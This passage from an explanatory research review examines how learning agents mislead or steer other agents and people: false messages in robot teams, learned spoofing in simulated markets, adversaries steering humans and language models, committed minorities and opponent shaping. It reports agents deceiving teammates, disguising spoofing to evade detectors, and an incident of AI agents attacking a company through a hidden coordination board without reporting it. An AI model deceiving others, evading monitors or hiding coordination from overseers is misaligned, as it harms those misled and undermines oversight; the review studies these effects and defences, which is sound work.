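A is how much better the learner did than expected, and π_j(a_j) is the probability that robot j would take the action it took. ∇ stands for the effect of small changes in the learner's weights, and the sum runs over all the robots, including the frozen ones. A frozen robot's weights stay the same, but its next move depends on the messages it receives. If a teammate turned left and the learner then did better than expected, training adjusts the learner's messages to make that left turn more likely.

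A learner among ants would not normally have this advantage. By ordinary trial and error, it would learn only that a certain message tended to precede reward, whereas this calculation runs through the teammates' networks and shows how each would have responded to a slightly different message. The learner in the experiment was still not rewarded for influence itself, because A depends only on its own reward. But the experiment is stronger evidence that misleading teammates increases a learner's reward than that a learner could easily discover how to do it without access to their networks.

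### What the messages were worth

The other two tasks were split coverage and path planning. In split coverage, six robots start in the left half of a map and score only for squares in the right half. In path planning, 16 robots move around a warehouse-like 12-by-12 grid, and each has its own goal square. Two robots cannot occupy the same square, and none can see where the others are. A robot earns a point for each step, out of 50, that it spends at its goal.

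The table gives average scores over 100 test runs, with the learner's messages switched on and off.

| Task | Learner, messages on | Learner, messages off | Average teammate, messages on | Average teammate, messages off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 103.7 | 45.5 | 45.6 | 58.6 |
| Split coverage | 90.9 | 27.6 | 34.8 | 47.5 |
| Path planning | 37.7 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 28.0 |

Switching off the learner's messages is a silencing control. Without them, the learner scored less than its average teammate in every task, so it had not been winning by exploring or navigating better. In the coverage task, the messages account for 58.2 of its 103.7 points, a mediation of about 56 per cent. The same calculation gives 70 per cent for split coverage and 53 per cent for path planning.

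These shares may be too high, because Blumenkamp and Prorok seem to have silenced a learner that had trained with messages. A learner trained without messages might have found better ways to compete. Silencing it also deprives its teammates of information they are used to receiving, which could hurt them even if nobody had misled them.

Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, ran another control with the same software. They let the learner move as it liked but made it send correct messages. The team then did about as well as when the learner sent nothing, so most of the harm came from the false messages rather than the learner's presence.

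In split coverage, the five teammates lost 63.5 points in total because of the learner's messages and the learner gained 63.3, so nearly every square they lost went to the learner. In the coverage task, the teammates lost 65 points and the learner gained 58.2. In path planning, the 15 teammates lost about 287 points in total, while the learner gained only 20. Its messages cleared its way to its goal, but they also kept most of the other robots from reaching theirs.

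### Reading the messages

To find out what the learner was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network, the interpreter, to reconstruct the observation behind a message. They trained it on 50,000 examples from the cooperative robots. From new messages sent by those robots, it reconstructed the areas they had covered. From the learner's messages, it produced maps that did not match where the learner had been. In path planning, it decoded the learner's messages into a false goal.

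A poor match doesn't prove that the learner sent a false report, since it might have been sending noise or using its own code. But its teammates were frozen and could read only the code they had learned together, so the interpreter is a reasonable guide to how they would read a message. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained an interpreter on the combined messages inside each robot, which represent that robot's estimate of what the whole team has covered. When the learner could send messages, its teammates' estimates became wrong.

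The learner's messages stopped doing harm when the agents had nothing to compete for. A wall separated the learner in the left half of the map from its teammates in the right half, but messages could still cross. The learner covered its own half, the teammates did as well as before, and switching off the messages made no difference. So harmful messages emerged only where they could increase the learner's reward.

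### Do the misled teammates have a different goal?

The simplest description of the misled robots is that they have the same goal as before but a false map. Each robot still follows the policy it learned in training and heads for squares that it estimates are uncovered, which would make sense if its estimate were correct. An experimenter who inferred the robots' reward using their own estimates of the map should find the same reward with and without the false messages. Someone who used the true map would conclude that covering certain squares was no longer part of the robots' goal.

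It is harder to say whether the learner redirected the robots. Ants that follow a false trail to the learner's target actively do what the learner is rewarded for. The robots mostly help the learner by leaving squares for it to cover, much like the ants that fled from an alarm scent and left their food behind. That case counted as borderline manipulation under the working test, and the coverage tasks do too. Path planning is closer to disruption, because the teammates lost much more than the learner gained.

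Whether the learner did any harm depends on the goal we ascribe to the robots. If each robot's goal is to score points, the harm is obvious. If the team's goal is to explore the map, the final result hardly changed. The scores in the coverage task add up to about 332 squares with the false messages and 339 without them, out of roughly 346 free squares. Blumenkamp and Prorok wanted the robots to cover the map as quickly as possible, so the main harm to the team may have been lost time, which final scores do not measure.

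The walled map is also only a partial test of target dependence. It shows that the false messages depend on the learner's incentives, but not that the learner could send its teammates anywhere on the map. Testing that would require separate learners, each rewarded for a different part of it.

### Defences against false messages

The teammates recovered when Blumenkamp and Prorok let them resume training alongside the learner. Their average rose to 60.8 in the coverage task, 50.8 in split coverage and 27.1 in path planning. The learner's scores fell to 32.9, 10.4 and 5.6, less than it had earned against the original team without communicating. But the runner and the Go programs described earlier also recovered from one adversary and then lost to new ones, so a team that recovers from one learner may still be vulnerable to another.

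Piazza and Behzadan designed a defence that requires no retraining. Each robot calculates the move it would have made given the sender's reported observations, and compares this with the sender's actual move. If the learner reports that the squares to the north are already covered and then heads north, its teammates trust it less. Trust starts at 100 per cent and rises or falls with the sender's record.

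This defence did about as well as a filter that learns what normal messages look like and rejects the rest. After the team retrained, its messages no longer matched what the filter had learned, and the filter stopped being effective, while the trust system was unaffected. But the trust system requires the robots to share the same policy, send their observations in a readable form and have a third party confirm their positions. It also distrusted honest teammates more often than it trusted the learner. A learner could pass the check by behaving as if its false map were true, but it would then have to avoid the squares it wanted.

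Later work has looked for more general defences. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes training the agents under attack, and criticises earlier methods for treating abnormal messages without changing how the agents communicate. According to *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026), existing defences are specific to the kind of attack assumed in training, so a new kind requires retraining the whole team. It also points out that a false message can do lasting damage, because a robot that accepts it will use it to interpret later messages. For agents that communicate in ordinary language, *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) proposes finding and correcting individual misleading sentences.

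### A market in which few traders read the signal

A stock exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which traders are offering to buy and sell. It is rather like a pheromone trail, since traders can read each order without knowing who left it. Suppose a trader who owns shares places large orders to buy more at slightly below the current price. Other traders take the orders as a sign of demand and raise their own bids. The first trader then sells at the higher price and cancels the orders.

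This is spoofing, which United States law defines as making an offer to buy or sell "with the intent to cancel" it before anybody accepts (quoted in Byrd 2022, *Learning Not to Spoof*).

Byrd's simulated market has 1,010 traders that follow fixed rules. Five hundred "zero-intelligence" traders place orders at random around a private estimate of the share's value. Another 500 "value" traders buy when the price is below their private estimate and sell when it is above. The remaining ten trade very fast and predict short-term price movements from the balance of orders in the order book, so only they can respond to a false order as a signal.

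Before training a learner, Byrd tested a scripted spoofer over 1,160 simulated trading days, some of them with the deceptive part of its strategy switched off. Spoofing harmed only the ten traders that read the order book, and larger false orders did more harm, up to a limit. The other thousand traders did slightly better. This is strong evidence that spoofing worked through what traders saw in the order book, because those that didn't read it served as a control. Speed alone doesn't explain the spoofer's profits, since the version without deception was also much faster than the other traders but made far less money. An even cleaner test would hide the false orders from the same ten traders.

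In Byrd's figures, the average profits multiplied by the number of traders add up to almost exactly zero, so the losses can be traced to whoever gained. The ten order-book readers together lost about $2.43 million a day. The spoofer received about $89,000 of this, less than 4 per cent, and the rest went to the thousand traders that ignore the book. Byrd suggests that the readers had previously been exploiting those traders. But nine of the ten readers were already losing money alongside a scripted honest trader, so it seems likelier that the thousand traders sold the readers shares at inflated prices.

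### How the learner found spoofing

Byrd then replaced the scripted spoofer with a learner. The learner observes a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owns shares, whether the price is good for buying or selling, whether it has unfilled orders, and whether the market has moved since it placed them. None of these facts is about other traders.

The learner has six actions, none of which is spoofing by itself. It can buy immediately, offer to buy slightly below the current price, sell everything, cancel its orders, replace them at the new price, or do nothing. It earns the profit or loss on each sale, minus a small fee for every request it sends to the exchange.

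The learner estimates the future reward from each action in each situation, and adjusts the estimate after seeing what happens. Early on, it sometimes offers to buy more shares when it already owns some. It pays a fee for the offer, but the order-book readers react by pushing up the price, so its next sale brings in more. The learner then raises its estimate for such offers and makes them more often. Spoofing can develop in this way from individually harmless actions.

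As a control, Byrd trained another learner that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. It made about $405 a day, while the unrestricted learner made between $23,644 and $120,997, depending on the size of its offers. The restricted learner trained without the missing actions, which avoids the weakness of the silencing test in the robot team. But honest traders also make and cancel offers, and the restriction removed those legitimate uses too, so spoofing may not explain the whole difference.

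The learner's profit was highest with false offers of 1,500 shares. With 2,500, its profit fell by about half, while the average loss of nine of the order-book readers rose from $546,697 to $756,587. Byrd thinks the learner's occasional very large losses occurred when someone accepted an offer it would otherwise have cancelled.

### Learning not to spoof

To discourage spoofing, Byrd trained a detector on 2.6 million simulated sequences of 20 actions, about 3 per cent of them from spoofers. The detector uses only the type of each action and whether it concerns buying or selling, and outputs a score D between 0 and 1. On sequences it had not trained on, it wrongly flagged 36 as spoofing and missed one case of spoofing.

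One way to use the detector is to reduce the reward for a profitable sale:

reward = profit · (1 − D)

If D is 0.8, a profit of $1,000 counts as $200. The other way is to reduce the estimated value of any action that would make the learner's recent history look more like spoofing, so the learner chooses it less often. The table shows average daily profits per trader in dollars. The column for order-book readers leaves out the reader closest to the exchange, which Byrd reports separately.

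| Trader being tested | Detector score | Its profit | Order-book readers | Value traders | Zero-intelligence traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted honest trader | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 | −30 | 55 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 | −32 | 59 |
| Unrestricted learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 | 3,413 | 10,510 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 | 263 | 1,268 |
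| Learner with reduced action values | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 | 227 | 1,263 |

Byrd concludes that the guided learners make good profits without learning to spoof, but the order-book readers' losses cast doubt on this. Those losses are about a ninth of those with the unrestricted learner but still nearly 50 times those with the restricted one, and the traders that ignore the book gain again. The guided learners may still spoof occasionally, or may have found a form of spoofing that the detector does not recognise. Byrd equates spoofing with a high detector score and acknowledges that the guidance can inhibit only what the detector recognises.

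Evasion is a realistic concern, since *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes research in which an order-placing model learned to disguise spoofing as market making, the ordinary business of offering both to buy and to sell. A detector could instead focus on an order's effect. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) used cryptocurrency exchange data to predict price moves, taking into account the size of new orders and their distance from the best price. Such a model can help identify orders that could mislead the market, even if the trader's actions don't resemble a known case.

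### Would a learner spoof a real market?

Some early models made manipulation easy for the learner to discover. For example, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) gave its learner actions such as "Manipulative Buy", so the learner only had to learn when to use them.

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, supplied no such action. They worked out when spoofing would be the best policy for a market maker, which means that any algorithm that finds the best policy will spoof. Their model describes the balance of the order book as

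imbalance = (B − S) / (B + S)

where B and S are the numbers of shares on offer at the best buying and selling prices. Suppose there are 100 shares on each side, and a market maker who wants to buy places a large order to sell 200. The imbalance falls from 0 to −0.5. Cartea and colleagues call a book "sell-heavy" if this number is below −1/3, and other traders tend to expect the price to drop and hurry to sell. In Nasdaq data for Apple from April 2023, immediate sell orders arrived 0.179 times per second when the book was balanced and 0.606 times when it was sell-heavy. The market maker's real order to buy is therefore more likely to find a seller.

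For every stock examined, spoofing was the best policy if the market maker was willing enough to risk holding unwanted shares. However, the arrival rates come from imbalances that were already in the data. If bad news caused both the imbalance and the rush to sell, a false order might produce the imbalance without the rush. The result is therefore what a learner would do if traders reacted to false imbalances as they did to the recorded ones. A test of mediation would need to measure how traders react to the false ones.

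*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) removed the other traders. In its market, buying v shares raises the price by an amount proportional to v^0.1, and selling lowers it by the same rule. Buying ten shares moves the price only 1.26 times as much as buying one, so it can be profitable to buy gradually and then sell everything at once. After 500 practice rounds, the learner bought for 20 steps and sold in the last one. Its profit was statistically significant except when prices were very volatile.

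Economists call this price manipulation, but it involves no population that the learner could mislead. The training reward also makes it doubtful that the learner discovered the strategy. The reward added the price of shares bought, whereas a cash account would subtract it, so the learner gained directly from buying. The rules forced it to sell at the end. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the learner sold first instead. They also cite a more relevant study by Takanobu Mizuta, in which a genetic algorithm discovered a similar strategy in an artificial market where other traders followed price trends.

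Learners may also be able to mislead traders with words. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) trained a learner that chooses how many shares to trade and how positive or negative a sentiment to express about the stock. A language model writes a social media post expressing that sentiment. A second trader with fixed rules reads a sample of posts and buys or sells according to the prevailing sentiment. The learner earns reward only for increases in the value of its own portfolio.

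Byrd ran the market with and without the learner's posts, using real order data for eight companies' shares and one fund. With the posts, the learner's average daily profit rose by 50 per cent, from about $533 to $803. The other trader's average loss grew by 14 per cent, or only about $2.50, so almost all of the learner's extra profit must have come from elsewhere in the market. The gain is also uncertain, because daily profits for most stocks varied by well over $1,000. If the 180 runs in each condition are treated as independent, the $270 difference is not statistically significant. Byrd also tested the learner on the same hour of data it had trained on. Comparing runs with and without the posts is a good way to isolate their effect, but the test needs more days of data.

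### Intent to cancel

The spoofing learner in Byrd's first market had only estimates of how much reward each action would bring, so it did not plan to cancel its orders in any sense a court would readily recognise. Under the behavioural criterion from earlier, it still intended to raise the price, because an optimal learner would not pay the fees for false orders if the price were certain to rise anyway.

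The US definition of spoofing requires a different intention, the intention to cancel an order. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the ban, adds in its guidance that reckless trading is not spoofing. Byrd infers that a firm might not break the rule if its learner spoofed by accident.

A further difficulty is that the market maker Cartea and colleagues studied sometimes benefits when another trader accepts the misleading order, because it can then quickly trade back at a profit. The order misleads other traders just as much, although the market maker does not intend to cancel it. The European regulator's definition, quoted in *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024), refers instead to placing orders on one side of the book while intending to trade on the other. That would cover this case better, but it still requires an intention.

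The intention could belong to the people who run the learner. Someone who trains a program to maximise profit intends the profit but may not know how the program makes it. They would find it harder to claim ignorance after reading the program's order history or seeing it spoof in a simulation. Byrd proposes that regulators recommend or require firms to use several detectors to guide their trading programs. Firms would then look for spoofing whether or not anyone had intended it.

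## Populations that are complex or keep learning

Scripted traders and frozen robots respond to a given situation in the same way however often that response has turned out badly. People and language models remember what happened and adjust. But remembering does not necessarily change an agent's policy, just as an ant keeps the same policy when it switches from searching to returning. The policy changes only if experience alters the rule that turns memories into actions. Erasing the memories restores the original agent if only the memories have changed, but not if the rule has changed too.

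### Training against a model of people

A learner may need hundreds of thousands of practice steps, far more than volunteers will complete. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a model of people for this practice instead. They first recorded people doing a task without any adversary. They then trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier events from one step to the next, to predict each person's next choice. They froze this network and trained an adversary against it, so the adversary learned from a fixed population of simulated people.

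In the first task, each participant chose 100 times between a left and a right square, earning a cent for each smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each side would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the task. It scored whenever the participant chose the target side, which the researchers had fixed in advance. The frozen network tracked each participant's choices and passed its summary to the adversary.

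In simulations, the adversary began by rewarding the target side several times in a row. Once the simulated person kept choosing that side, the adversary placed rewards on the other side when the person was unlikely to choose it, which used up the quota unnoticed. It then rewarded the target side only occasionally, saving the remaining rewards to draw the person back after a switch. Some simulated people tended to try the other side once, find nothing and return, so the adversary placed a reward there just after they had left.

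| Task | What the adversary controls | What it scores for | Result with new participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | When each side pays | Choices of the target side | 70% of choices went to the target |
| Pressing a key for one kind of shape but not another | The order of the shapes | Mistakes | 11.7 mistakes per person, compared with 9.5 for a random order |
| Investing with a partner | The partner's repayments | Its own earnings, or equal earnings | Higher earnings or a smaller gap, depending on the objective |

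The first task is nearly a pure test of mediation. The adversary could not choose for the participants or take anything from them, so it could influence them only through their reactions to the rewards. However, it is doubtful that the manipulation left participants worse off. Someone who chose at random would collect 25 of the 50 rewards on average, and someone who took every reward on the target side and none on the other would also collect 25.

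The second task shows disruption, since the adversary scored points for any mistake. It did not observe the participants, but it put more of the rare "don't press" shapes toward the end, when people were more likely to respond to them wrongly.

The investment task tests target dependence. In each of ten rounds, the participant received 20 units and could invest any amount. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary rewarded for its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. An adversary rewarded for equal earnings also built trust early, but continued to repay enough to keep investments high and split the proceeds evenly. The participants' behaviour shifted with the adversary's objective, as the working test requires.

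These adversaries worked much better against the population they were trained on. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary for the first task, this time against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. It got Q-learning to choose the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but the model of people only 58.1 per cent. The adversary trained against the model of people got that model to choose the target 76.4 per cent of the time, but Q-learning only 55.2 per cent. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a learner that steers scripted agents would steer people, or the reverse.

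In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues described choices in the first two tasks with a network of only four internal units. People differed in how susceptible they were to the manipulation, and features of their decision-making beforehand predicted this, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36 per cent who resisted had been nearly indifferent between the options. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary reshapes the whole pattern of a person's decisions. Testing whether that change outlasts the session would take a second session with ordinary rewards.

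Comparing a trained agent with a scripted schedule of rewards, like the hand-written attacks on Go programs, would show how much training adds. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025) describes a competition between algorithms with 3,521 participants and the same limit of 25 rewards per side. One entry assigned rewards to the target side in a regular pattern with growing gaps, and suspended the pattern when the participant chose the other side.

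### The same attack on language models

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, but each new prompt can include the conversation so far, so its behaviour may change as the conversation grows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, applied Dezfouli and colleagues' method to four models, all now old. Each model played a space explorer looking for gold on planet X or planet Y, and each prompt listed the model's earlier choices and their results. The adversary again had 25 rewards to give for each option, and it always tried to steer the model towards planet X.

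| Model | Chose planet X without the adversary | Chose planet X with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

Three of the four models were easier to steer than people were. Without the adversary, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 chose planet X almost every time in some runs and planet Y almost every time in others, a split that their averages don't show. They tended to stick with whichever planet had given rewards early on, even after many failures, so the adversary only had to make sure that the early rewards were on planet X. Gemini-1.5 is stronger evidence of steering because it had consistently preferred planet Y without the adversary.

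In the investment task, the adversary that maximised its own earnings made 377 units from GPT-3.5, compared with 273 from people. But GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that they earned more than the adversary, and Gemini-1.5 also earned more, by 224 units to 205. A model that is easy to steer in one task may therefore be hard to exploit in another, and how trusting it is seems to matter as much as how predictable it is.

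### Committed minorities

When language models talk to each other, each one's output becomes part of the others' memory, so influence can spread through a group. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this with the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each pick a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five rounds. The groups settled on a single letter, although the game rewards only agreement within a pair.

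The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one of two letters and introduced agents that always gave the other letter. Once there were enough of these committed agents, all the other agents switched. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the group (1 agent in 48) to 67 per cent (16 in 24), depending on the language model and on which letter the group had started with.

Agents with no history chose each letter about equally often, so the difference came from how they responded to experience. After two mismatches, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, agents running Llama 3.1, one of the models, chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Asymmetries like this add up as agents meet, and they make one letter much easier to dislodge than the other.

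The committed agents follow a script, so these experiments show that the population can be steered, but not that a learner would discover how. That should not be hard to discover, because a learner that earned a point whenever another agent used its letter would only have to learn to keep using that letter.

A learning agent might also learn which positions in a network to occupy. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reused fixed agents that four of its authors had earlier made from language models by recording the probability of each word for every possible memory. With two words and up to five remembered rounds, there are only 1,365 possible memories (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024), so a simulation can look up each response instead of running the model. This made it possible to simulate 10,000 agents on a network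 where most had few neighbours and a few "hubs" had many. In the median case, committed agents had to make up 35 per cent of the population if they occupied the least connected positions, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 3 per cent if they occupied the hubs.

Random placement serves as a control here because the committed agents follow the same script and differ only in position. A learner that found the hubs on its own would need about a sixth as many committed agents to overturn a convention as it would with random placement. In an ant colony, the equivalent learner would mark the fork that every ant passes instead of a side branch that few ants use.

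### Influence or inclination?

In 15 of the conditions Passaro and colleagues tested, the convention collapsed without any committed agents. All 15 involved Llama 3.1, and Flint Ashery and colleagues had also seen groups of that model abandon the weaker letter on their own. An experimenter who added a few committed agents in these conditions, without a control run, would have wrongly credited them with the collapse.

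Agents that share a bias can also appear to be influencing one another. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran the naming game with a list of ten names in the same order for every agent. Groups agreed quickly, but largely because the agents already favoured the same names. When each agent saw the list in its own random order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists, which prevents agreement due to a shared preference for a position in the list, but not for a particular letter.

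The same problem arises outside the laboratory. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working on a cybersecurity test attacked the company Hugging Face and coordinated through a hidden message board. One agent reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing so. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may have helped the agents justify what they were doing anyway. Agents that might have objected would rarely have seen the board, which could also explain why there is no evidence that any agent tried to stop or report the attack.

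Software agents allow a cleaner test than people do, because an experimenter can copy an agent just before it opens the board, then show some copies the real messages and others an empty board. If both groups carried on with the attack equally often, the board attracted agents that were already inclined to attack. If the copies that saw the messages did so more often, the messages mattered. Agents on the board also shared working exploits, however, so the messages may have enabled an attack that others already wanted to attempt, rather than made them want to attempt it. Showing a third group of copies the exploits without any mention of what their peers were doing would help to separate these two explanations.

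Group votes raise a similar difficulty. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, malicious agents that were prompted rather than trained tried to get a group to give a particular wrong answer. On general-knowledge questions, groups running GPT-5-Nano gave that answer 44 per cent of the time when the attackers worked independently and 59 per cent when they built on each other's arguments. How often a group gives a preset answer is a better measure of redirection than a fall in accuracy. But without the paper's proposed defence, the attackers also vote, so these figures combine persuasion with the attackers' own votes. To measure mediation, an experimenter should count only the honest agents that moved to the preset answer, and subtract the number that choose it when no attacker is present.

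### Shaping how others learn

If the other agents are still training, the learner's actions become part of their experience and can change their policies. Opponent shaping means choosing actions partly for this effect.

Suppose two agents, A and B, meet repeatedly, and helping costs the helper 1 point and gives the other agent 3. B helps with probability q. If B helped last time, A helps with probability r, and otherwise A does nothing. Their average rewards per round are

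V_A = 3q − rq

V_B = 3rq − q

With r and q both at 0.5, A earns 1.25 points and B earns 0.25. If A treats B's behaviour as fixed, it should lower r, because returning fewer favours saves points. But once r falls below one third, helping loses B points, so B learns to stop helping and eventually neither agent earns anything.

LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, includes the other agent's next learning step in the calculation. A changes r in proportion to

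∂V_A/∂r + η · (∂²V_B/∂r∂q) · (∂V_A/∂q)

The first term is the ordinary one, the direct effect of r on A's reward. In the second term, η is the size of B's learning steps. The first bracket measures how a change in r alters what B learns, and the second bracket measures how much A gains if B helps more. In the example, the first term is −0.5 and the second is η · 3 · 2.5. If η is 0.1, the total is 0.25, so A returns more favours and B learns to help more often. In practice, r and q stand for all the weights in two neural networks.

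For a fixed population, η is zero and the second term disappears. A learner among scripted ants can therefore change what the ants encounter but not how they respond to it. Shaping a learning agent can give it a different goal in the strongest sense, because the agent's rule changes. To test this, an experimenter could save a copy of B before and after training with A, then put both copies in the same situations with A absent. If they respond differently, B's policy has changed. A third copy, trained for the same time with an agent that does no shaping, would show how much of the change is due to A.

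Shaping often leads to cooperation because B learns to help A only if A makes helping worthwhile. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary learners usually end up defecting. Two LOLA agents instead learned something close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

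However, A benefits B only to increase its own score. If A could keep r fixed while B adapted fully, A would do best with r just above one third. B would then learn to help every time for almost no gain, while A earned nearly 2.67 points per round. Both would be better off than if neither helped, so this would count as guidance under the working test, although B might reasonably object to such an unequal split.

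LOLA's second derivatives are expensive to calculate and noisy, and the original method also assumes that A can see B's weights. Advantage Alignment, published by Juan Duque and colleagues in 2024, avoids both problems. It uses advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the agent's average in the same situation. At each time t, A replaces its own advantage with

shaped_t = own_t + βγ · (Σ γ^(t−k) · own_k) · other_t

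where the sum runs over all earlier times k. Here other_t is B's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of shaping. The sum measures how well the interaction has gone for A so far. A then changes its policy in the direction

average of Σ γ^t · shaped_t · ∇ log π(a_t)

which is the standard update with shaped_t in place of own_t.

Suppose that helping now has an advantage of −0.5 for A and 1 for B, and βγ is 0.5. If the sum of A's past advantages is 2, the shaped advantage is −0.5 + 0.5 · 2 · 1 = 0.5, and A becomes more likely to help. If the sum is −2, the shaped advantage is −1.5, and A becomes less likely to help. The rule thus encourages helping an agent when past interactions with it have gone well and discourages it when they have gone badly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the rule also produced something like tit-for-tat. A still has to estimate B's advantages,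 which requires knowing B's rewards. The method also assumes that B is more likely to choose actions that B estimates to be more valuable.

### Acting on the reward itself

In some robot teams, robots can influence each other more directly during training by sending rewards to their teammates, and each robot learns how much to send. *PIMbot* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when one robot abuses this ability. In the paper's main task, a robot earns 10 points by leaving through a door. The door opens only if enough of the others pull a lever, and a robot loses a point whenever it moves.

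One manipulator ignored the rewards its teammates sent but kept sending its own. It earned more than any of them, presumably by leaving while others pulled the lever. The team also learned the task sooner, after 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000 with two robots, and 10,500 instead of 14,000 with four. The PIMbot researchers think this happened because the manipulator didn't respond to its teammates' rewards, which made its behaviour steadier and easier to adapt to. This is the study's best evidence of redirection, because the teammates learned a division of labour that served the manipulator. It is weaker evidence of harm, since some robot has to pull the lever in any solution.

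Another manipulator sent every teammate a constant 50 points, more than any action in the task could earn. The team sometimes succeeded during the first 1,800 episodes, while the robots were still exploring, but its success rate then fell almost to zero. According to the researchers, the constant reward hides the differences between actions, so the teammates have nothing to learn from. A simpler explanation may be that the teammates lose points by opening the door, if the manipulator keeps sending them until somebody opens it. Giving each robot the same total regardless of when the episode ended would show which explanation is right.

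Most of the other attacks caused disruption. A robot that stood still made the task impossible when every robot had to take part, but not when the team had one to spare. This missing-teammate effect also complicates the StarCraft studies. Another attack combined false rewards with deliberately bad actions against teams playing a hunting game, in which everyone has to cooperate to catch a stag. Teams trained with a method that encourages reciprocity normally succeeded 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and the attack cut this almost to zero. The attacker was trying to break up cooperation, so the result is little evidence of whether it could have led the team to some other goal.

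### Populations that adapt to being misled

Agents that keep learning can also stop responding to a manipulator, as the robot team did when it resumed training. However, the retrained runners and Go programs lost again to new adversaries. Evolution can similarly change both the senders and the receivers of a signal. In a 2009 experiment, Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller evolved robots that searched for food and could emit blue light. The robots soon became good at finding food while still flashing at random. Because they gathered at the food, the light was brightest there, and other robots could use it to find the food faster.

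Because the robots were competing for the food, selection then favoured those that revealed less about it by emitting less light nearby. They were concealing information rather than sending false signals, and no robot had a fixed population to exploit. Their lights continued to reveal some information, because each robot gained less by hiding its own light as the lights became less informative overall. A false trail among scripted ants never loses its value in this way, so experiments with fixed populations may overstate how long a trick would keep working on agents that can learn to ignore it.
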